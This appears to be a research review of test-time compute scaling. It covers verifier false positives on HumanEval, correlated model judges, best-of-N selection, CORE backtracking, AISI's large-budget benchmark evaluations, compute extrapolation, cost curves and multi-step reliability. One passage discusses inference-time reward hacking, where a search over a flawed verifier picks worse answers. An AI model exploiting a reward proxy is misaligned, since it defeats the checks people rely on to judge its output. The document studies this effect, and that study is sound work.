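Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much an imperfect verifier limits test-time search for code. They used the original tests of the programming benchmark HumanEval as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to integers passed the original tests, which contained only integers.

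Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set than those from stronger models. Some models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt no matter how many attempts they made, because even their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Iyengar's results on the same benchmark seem to contradict this, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, and describes the result as a replication.

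Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all correct programs. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's percentage is lower because it makes far fewer errors, even though its errors are harder to detect.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of returning a wrong program. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, −c to a wrong one that passed the verifier, and 0 to no answer. In the 68% example above, returning an accepted program has an average value of 0.68 − 0.32c, so it is better than giving no answer only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 2.1 times the value of a correct one.

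With c = 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the calculation ignored the computation used. More attempts can do harm because models usually solve the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Wrong programs accumulated more slowly for the Code Llama models, so more attempts were worthwhile, especially when the penalty for errors was low.

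HumanEval's original tests are unusually thin, so they accept incorrect programs more often. But larger test suites have faults too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected supposedly correct reference solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

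### Judges that make the same mistakes

A language model can judge answers where no tests exist, but it may be far less accurate than the verifier in the example. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on solutions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote for 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance by a judge picked at random therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8, which would raise a 10% chance to 17%.

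Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar replaced a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly picked judge. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final results hardly changed.

On GPQA, by contrast, using nine verdicts instead of one cut the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter, and success with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling only if they increase t/f. Developers can use a small sample of answers with known results to check this before paying for more judges. These judges predate current models, so their error rates are probably out of date.

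### How harder search finds a verifier's faults

Many systems use best-of-N, which returns the answer the verifier scores highest, rather than accepting or rejecting each answer. With 64 attempts, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) that the winning score is in the top 1% of all the scores the model's attempts could get. A verifier that is accurate on average can therefore still select bad answers if its scores are wrong in that top 1%. With more attempts, the selection depends on an even smaller top fraction of the scores.

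Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain one way this can go wrong. They treat each score as the true quality of a candidate plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Suppose one candidate is correct, the other n − 1 are wrong, and the correct one is better by Δ. The best of the wrong scores will exceed its candidate's true quality by roughly

σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

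because the wrong candidate with the luckiest error comes out on top. This exceeds Δ once n passes 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates, and if Δ is three times σ, it is about 91. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each one in several ways and keeps the best results. With four partial solutions and a verifier trained to judge individual steps, three small models scored 3.4 to 8.9 points higher than with no search. When steps were scored by the probability the model assigned to its own text, one model's score stayed level and the other two fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The 5.4-point loss is uncertain because its standard error is about 3.6 points.

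Their calculation assumes that every additional candidate is wrong. The conclusion changes when a model makes independent attempts, because correct answers accumulate too. For that case, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that more attempts never lower the average quality of the chosen answer if the verifier's errors are normally distributed and do not depend on the answer's quality.

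More attempts can make the selected answer worse if the verifier makes very large errors more often than a normal distribution would predict. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a good answer, and with enough attempts the selection becomes no better than random. It can become worse than random if the verifier's errors vary most on bad answers.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this pattern on GSM8K. But Gui and colleagues found few failures when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 attempts per question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and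 task, all in programming. One reward model there lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with a single attempt.

Failures may be more common in longer searches. If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, a search with 32 attempts usually won't encounter it, while a search with 10,000 attempts will probably encounter it about ten times.

### Using the reason for a failure

A verifier can explain why a solution failed as well as accept or reject it. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this explanation to decide how far back the search should go. The explanation is a set of earlier decisions that cannot all appear in the same correct solution. The program returns to the most recent decision in that set, skips everything after it, and never tries the same combination again.

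Their example is the 24 Game, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, then adds the other 4 to 6, and gets 14. Ordinary backtracking would change the last step, then the one before. But no combination of the remaining 4, 4 and 6 makes 24, so the verifier marks only the first step as wrong. The search then goes straight back to the start and can find 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24.

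The team first measured the effect on graph colouring, where the solver must give linked points different colours. An exact program supplied the explanations, and both methods tried the options in the same order. The median number of checks fell from 223.5 to 134.5 (39.8%) with 30 points, and by 35.0% with 36 points. On the smallest graphs, there was little backtracking to avoid.

They then used two language models on five sets of problems in arithmetic, mathematics, the 24 Game, block stacking and programming. The comparison is with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising:

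| Model | Method | Average success | Checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tree of Thoughts | 72.5% | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CORE | 75.9% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tree of Thoughts | 81.8% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | CORE | 84.2% | 12.0 |

The largest gains, of 5 and 6 points, came in block stacking, where a program can determine exactly which earlier move prevents a later one. With less precise explanations, in which the verifier simply attributed the failure to every step so far, the smaller model's success fell to 71.8%, below Tree of Thoughts.

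CORE provably never discards a correct solution if every explanation is sound. It also finds a solution whenever one exists, as long as the model eventually proposes every legal step and the budget does not run out. The experiments with language models allowed only 32 checks per problem, so they had no guarantee of success.

A sound explanation can also be hard to get. In the 24 Game, the verifier has to try every way of combining the remaining numbers to prove that the first step was wrong, and a program that can do this could solve the whole puzzle without a language model. CORE is most useful where a program can prove that certain decisions conflict but can't easily find a solution itself.

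### Search that does not fully trust its scores

For tasks without a sound verifier, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine a fallible one with a vote. The model proposes one step at a time. One verifier estimates the chance V that the step is correct, and another estimates the chance Q that the solution so far will lead to the right answer. The program accepts the step with probability

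(V · Q)^α

where α sets how strongly the search relies on the verifiers. If V is 0.9, Q is 0.8 and α is 1, the program accepts the step 72% of the time. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five complete solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

Because the choice is random, the program sometimes keeps a low-scoring step and drops a high-scoring one. This makes the five solutions less likely to share the same verifier error than if the program always took the highest score. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with the new method at α = 10. Computation is in trillions of operations per MATH problem.

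| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 45 |
| Beam search using V | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 79.0% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 217 |
| New method | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search using the verifier V did well on MATH, whose problems were similar to those V had trained on. But on science questions, it scored 11 points lower than a single attempt by the same model, despite using over a hundred times as much computation.

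The new method beats the best alternative by 2.4 points, but this lead depends on α. With α = 1, the average is only 59.5%. The method also uses more than six times as much computation as the vote of 25, mainly because the verifiers are much larger than the model that writes the solutions. A larger vote would be a fairer comparison, though its accuracy would probably soon stop improving.

### Proof checkers and slow experiments

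Long searches work best in mathematics when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Barring bugs in the checker, f is zero and the ceiling disappears. Brown and colleagues included 130 competition problems in Lean, and each additional problem with a correct attempt counted as solved. If the checker runs out of time before confirming a valid proof, the system can generate more attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues point out.

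This matters most when correct proofs are very rare. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds. With an exact check, a system has an even chance of finding a proof within about 690,000 attempts, and it can rely on any proof that passes. With a verifier that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 0.1% of wrong ones, about 1,050 wrong proofs would pass for every correct one. The exact check makes a search of this length worthwhile, although it does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

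Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If they want a result about all whole numbers but write one about even numbers by mistake, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This problem is manageable because reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Exact checks on final answers also depend on human input. Of the GSM8K problems that Brown and colleagues tested, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

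A model can propose thousands of drug compounds in a day, but finding out whether one works in patients takes years, so a fallible judge has to choose which ones to test. Suppose one compound in 1,000 would work, and the judge accepts 95% of the compounds that would work and 5% of the rest. About 1.9% of the accepted compounds would work. A company that tests ten of them has a 17% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 1% if it picks ten proposed compounds at random. Proposing more compounds would not raise the 17% chance, but a judge that accepted only 0.1% of the compounds that wouldn't work would raise it to over 99%.

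## What larger test-time budgets buy

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens and count any unfinished task as a failure. The model could have finished some of these tasks with a larger budget. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much difference a larger budget makes.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five main benchmarks:

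- TerminalBench has tasks on a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro has real software engineering problems.
- FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam has hard questions from many academic fields.
- HealthBench has medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by doctors.

The study also reused earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity tests, with a partly different set of models. One is a set of 71 tasks in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single long attack with 32 milestones on a simulated network.

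On the main benchmarks, each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens. That is far more than a model can read at once, so the model regularly replaced the older part of its working text with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

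The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the one used in this study. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain, in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
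| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because its usual budget was already close to the one tested. The rate of improvement there was not far below FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, about 600 times the usual budget barely raised scores.

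The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. The test used only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain equals about 1.4 problems. The gain also varied widely between models, and the newer ones may have seen some of the problems in training.

In the cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most where a model can use it to search, run tools or check its own work. A medical conversation offers fewer such opportunities than a program or a computer network.

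### Second tries, with and without feedback

Repeated submissions helped on all five main benchmarks. This table gives the improvement from the first submission to the best result reached later in the run, in points:

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
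| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, it mainly kept the models trying new answers. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model repeated its answer, compared with 46% with feedback. The models typically made many short attempts and needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the total gain. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough.

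People with hard questions usually have no answer key, so the 9-point gain is more realistic than the 25-point one. Even 9 points is too optimistic, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. A user would still have to pick out the correct answer with an imperfect verifier. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

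Performance on HealthBench seems to improve by 13 to 16 points with resubmission but by only 0.3 with a larger budget, partly because the two analyses score it differently. The budget analysis used the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The resubmission analysis counted any score above 0.38 as a success, so an improvement from 0.37 to 0.39 turned a failure into a success.

The team also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as successful if any one succeeded. At the full budget, the ten runs did better by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, they matched the long run only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and even then three of the four newest models did better with one long run. This fits the theory that some problems need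 a minimum number of sequential steps, since splitting a small budget leaves every run too short.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model could score higher at a large budget because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
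- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Reach improved with newer models on all five main benchmarks and on the set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Reliability improved on all of these except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

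A more efficient model can still use more tokens per solved task on average if it also solves harder tasks. Suppose an old model solves only an easy task, using 50,000 tokens. A new model solves the same task with 40,000 tokens and a hard one with 400,000, so its average is 220,000. The team therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, and the main pattern stayed the same.

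Reach and reliability are harder to separate. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs has an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. At a 40% success rate, that chance is 66%. A task that enters a new model's reach may therefore be one the old model could already solve occasionally. The results show that newer models get more from large budgets, but not whether training added new solutions or made existing ones more likely.

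### How the budget changes time horizons

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work for a wider audience, reports much larger gains on software engineering. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of about a point or less on these benchmarks because they measure from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has happened.

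AISI also estimated how the budget affects a model's time horizon. An 80% time horizon of two hours means the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The best models on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

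The budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month figure still held for those models at the smaller budget, their doubling time at the larger budget would be about 2.9 months.

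AISI estimates performance at a smaller budget by counting a longer run as a failure if it has not succeeded within that many tokens. But a model planning for 50 million tokens may explore slowly at first, and so do worse at 2.5 million than it would if it had planned for that budget. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, therefore recommends telling agents their budget, and warns that results from cutting off long runs are not always comparable with results from runs given the smaller budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI on unsolved mathematics problems, reports a case in which a model paced its work to the wrong figure. The tool that tracked spending used incorrect prices, so the model saw a total of only about $160 when it had spent its full $300. If the models in AISI's tests also pace themselves, AISI's method underestimates how well they would do with small budgets.

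### Budgets larger than any in training

A model that learned to reason in traces of up to 100,000 tokens may not be able to make use of a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes scaling within the range of budgets seen in training from scaling beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation.

Tillman compares the test-time budget with N, the smallest budget such that tasks using at most N operations account for at least 99% of the training compute. Comparing it with the largest budget of any training task would be simpler, but a single unusual task could then change the result. Suppose one task uses 10²¹ operations and the rest use 10¹⁷ each. If there are a million ordinary tasks, the unusual one accounts for just under 1% of the compute, and N stays at 10¹⁷. With only 100,000 ordinary tasks, it accounts for 9%, and N rises to 10²¹. The rule therefore handles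 outliers well only in large training runs.

Tillman describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope p compares the actual improvement beyond N with a continuation of the earlier curve f:

performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, a model might score 50% at N, on a curve that would reach 70% at ten times N. If it reaches only 60%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 means compute beyond N adds nothing, and a slope of 1 means it helps as much as the earlier curve predicts.

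Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate. In his view, developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward, than in areas where progress is hard to see.

AISI's results fit this account. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the newer models. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On the shorter cybersecurity tasks, the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch and a recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models could not.

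This evidence is indirect because outsiders don't know how much compute developers use per task in training. A model that makes good use of 50 million tokens might have trained on runs of that length, in which case it is not extrapolating. A developer could settle the question for its own models by publishing the amount of compute it uses per task in training, along with a curve of performance against test-time compute.

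### Unsolved mathematics problems

The planar unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946, Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, without a special program to search through proof strategies.

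After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published a curve of their success rates. The curve is more informative than a single proof, which could come from a model that succeeds half the time or once in a thousand attempts. But OpenAI had tried a collection of Erdős problems and measured the curve on one that its model had already solved, so success rates on a typical open problem would probably be much lower.

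Extra search run by an external system can help a different model reach similar ideas. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem, without internet access. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's solution. Its developers chose the problem after seeing that AI could solve it.

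*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this selection by testing 68 conjectures that were still open. In September 2026, five models made one attempt at each, with up to $300 and 72 hours of work. Under these limits, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

### When more thinking hurts

Balachandran and colleagues found that using more tokens did not necessarily raise accuracy on hard problems. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, constructed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. One kind is a simple counting question with irrelevant details. For example, the model might be told that it has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% chance the apple is a Red Delicious, then asked how many fruits it has.

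Gema and colleagues found that Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted these details better but were more likely to mistake a problem for a familiar one it resembled. Longer reasoning also led models to rely on misleading patterns when they predicted students' grades. Because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, the results do not measure how common they are in ordinary use.

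In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted models to continue thinking, and accuracy first rose and then fell. They argue that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied. Suppose the answers to a numerical question follow a normal distribution whose average is 10 too high. If they are tightly clustered, almost none will be correct. More variation puts more answers near the correct value until the standard deviation reaches 10, and beyond that it puts fewer there. Using the same budget for several independent attempts and a majority vote worked better in their experiments.

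Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models generally benefit more from long runs. But the HealthBench answers that got worse after resubmission suggest the problem persists.

### What each further point costs

OpenAI's original charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME rising in an almost straight line as test-time compute increases. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal steps along it multiply compute by the same factor. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that many people misread such charts and were too impressed by the results.

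A straight line on this kind of chart means that

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the amount of compute, a is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If b is 20 and a score of 20% costs $1 per problem, then 40% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 80% costs $1,000. The first 20 extra points cost $9 and the last 20 cost $900. In general, equal gains in the score require exponentially more compute.

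Reported costs can also leave out failed attempts. *h1* (2026), which describes a system that proves theorems in Lean, gives the cost of attempts at Erdős problems only when they succeed. All 16 attempts at problem 125 ended in errors, so the paper reports no cost for it. METR describes an alternative called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $150 and succeeds one time in ten, a correct answer costs $1,500 on average.

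The cost of raising a benchmark score can grow exponentially even when the cost of solving each problem is fixed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 20 cost about $1 each to solve, 20 cost $10, 20 cost $100, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget then solves another 20 problems, which gives a straight line on the chart. AISI explains its own curves similarly, saying that a larger budget reaches another group of tasks that need more compute.

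### Larger tasks, distillation and falling prices

Higher spending on test-time compute need not be a bad sign if the extra compute goes to larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise. Models may take on tasks that would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. If a person would charge $50 for one task and $5,000 for another, a model that does them for $5 and $500 saves 90% on each. If the model instead cost $4,000 on the second task, it would save only 20%.

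AISI's data suggest that both things happen. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model needed on 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. It describes the relationship as roughly proportional, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. But in its examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, so tokens rise about a thousandfold while human time rises 60-fold. These examples fit the exponent only if it describes how human time grows with tokens. On that reading, with an exponent of 0.7, a task that takes a person ten times as long would take a model about 27 times as many tokens.

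The time horizons support the same conclusion. Raising the token limit twentyfold increased the best models' horizon only sevenfold, so the limit per hour of human work almost tripled. Larger tasks therefore explain much of the increase in tokens, but probably not all of it.

Distillation lets a developer run a search once and use the result many times. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* in January 2025, the writer Gwern argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 may be to generate training data for its successor. A developer can run a compute-intensive search, remove the dead ends from the successful traces, and train the next model on what remains. That model needs less search on similar problems. Jones found the same kind of trade-off in the board game Hex, where more training could replace search during play.

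Gwern's argument supports part of Ord's, since it assumes that search alone soon reaches a limit and that further progress needs a better model. Distillation also depends on knowing which searches succeeded, so it should work best where a program can check the answer. But it doesn't always work even there, as DeepSeek found when it failed to keep improving R1 through tree search.

Whether to spend on training or on search depends on how often people will use the model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at test time to match the original. Suppose the smaller training run saves $90 million but raises the cost of each task from 1 cent to 25 cents. Beyond 375 million tasks, it costs more overall.

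The third reply is that prices fall. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* put the cost of running o3 at its highest setting at about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same computation would cost $3 after three years. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the compute needed still grows exponentially with the score, but someone with a fixed budget would gain 20 points every year from lower prices alone.

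METR cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require more spending. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for people who want the best result today, and much weaker as a prediction of what the same result will cost in a few years.

### What evaluators should measure

If performance is still rising when a test ends, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve over a wide range of budgets, stating the rules on feedback and resubmission, and comparing models at equal budgets. Noam Brown makes a similar case in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Brown also proposes that companies account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which are their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

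The right budget for a safety evaluation depends on who might misuse the model. An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million tokens would report a two-hour horizon for cybersecurity tasks, while an attacker willing to use 50 million could get a 14-hour horizon from the same model. Results at low budgets also matter because they indicate what people with little money could do. As prices fall, more people can afford abilities that were once limited to governments and large companies, so tests at high budgets also help forecast what people will later be able to do cheaply.

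The feedback a model gets during a test should also match what it would get in real use. An attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, so telling the model when it has succeeded is realistic in a cybersecurity test. It is much less realistic for an open-ended question whose answer only an expert could judge.

Larger tests are expensive, so evaluators need a way to decide when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still rising by comparing it at the full budget with the score at half the budget:

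rate = [score(full) − score(half)] / log₁₀(2)

A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million is gaining about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI treats a rate below 1 point as a sign of weak growth. But time limits or a badly designed setup can also lower this rate, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. AISI is working on ways to find the smallest informative budget and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

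Compute extrapolation makes such predictions harder. If performance always stopped improving at the largest budgets used in training, a developer would know how far to test. Without that limit, a developer who measures performance up to $1,000 may not be able to predict it at $100,000. MIRI found a plateau in every period it studied, but the largest useful budget also grew over time, so a limit adequate for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

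METR lists several measures that compare a model's curve with a person's. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. METR's author thinks that on most tasks today, models do better with small budgets and people do better with large ones. If a model is ahead up to $2,000 and people are ahead beyond that, its expenditure horizon is $2,000. Unlike a score at a fixed budget, this measure rises only if the model improves relative to what people can do with the same money.

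## Do the gains carry over to tasks that demand high reliability?

Extra attempts help much less when every answer has to be right than when one good answer is enough. If a model succeeds in 90% of independent attempts, a mathematician who needs one proof is almost certain to get it from eight attempts (1 − 0.1⁸), but a pharmacy that has the model check eight prescriptions will get eight correct checks only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

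The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. If a task has N steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, then

success = (1 − ε)^N

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). To reach 99% overall, it needs about 99.99% accuracy per step, which means cutting its errors from one in 100 steps to one in 10,000. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes explicit that this formula assumes errors are independent and a single wrong step ruins the answer. Real models often violate both assumptions.

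### Errors that cluster, get corrected or spread

Errors may cluster in a few hard problems. Suppose a model judges 20 claims in each problem and gets 95% of them right on average. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in 36% of problems. If it instead gets half the claims wrong in 10% of problems and makes no errors in the rest, it gets all 20 right in 90% of problems.

*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal arguments, shows such clustering of errors. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where models solved at least one problem, they got every claim in a problem right more often than they would have if their errors were independent, up to 12.5 times as often. Multiplying step accuracies can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model gets a whole problem right.

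Correcting errors also helps. If a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, and never damages a correct step, the formula becomes

success = [1 − ε(1 − r)]^N

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task, and any uncorrected error causes failure, it succeeds 37% of the time. Correcting 90% of the errors raises the success rate to 90%, but reaching a 99% success rate requires correcting 99% of them.

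Actual recovery rates are much lower. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* measured how often a model still reached the right answer after a detected failure in its trace. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as models without thinking, but they still recovered only 23% of the time on one of those tasks, a set of visual puzzles. On one logic benchmark, the models without thinking recovered more often. When a trace contained no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

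Errors can also lead to more errors. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake. The later steps may have been harder, so this result alone doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

### Execution over thousands of steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes with a task whose steps are all equally hard. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a failure of execution.

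Without thinking, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Errors in the history also made larger models without thinking less accurate, but did not have this effect on recent thinking models.

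The team also measured how many steps each model could complete in a single turn with at least a 50% chance of making no mistakes. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps. R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

This is strong evidence that reasoning can improve reliability, not just the chance of occasional success. It fits the longer-computation view especially well because the task involves no search. But the baseline is weak, since a one-shot model can also write out a running total if allowed to.

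A 50% chance is also a low standard. If every step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps:

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% overall | Longest task at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | none |
| 99% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

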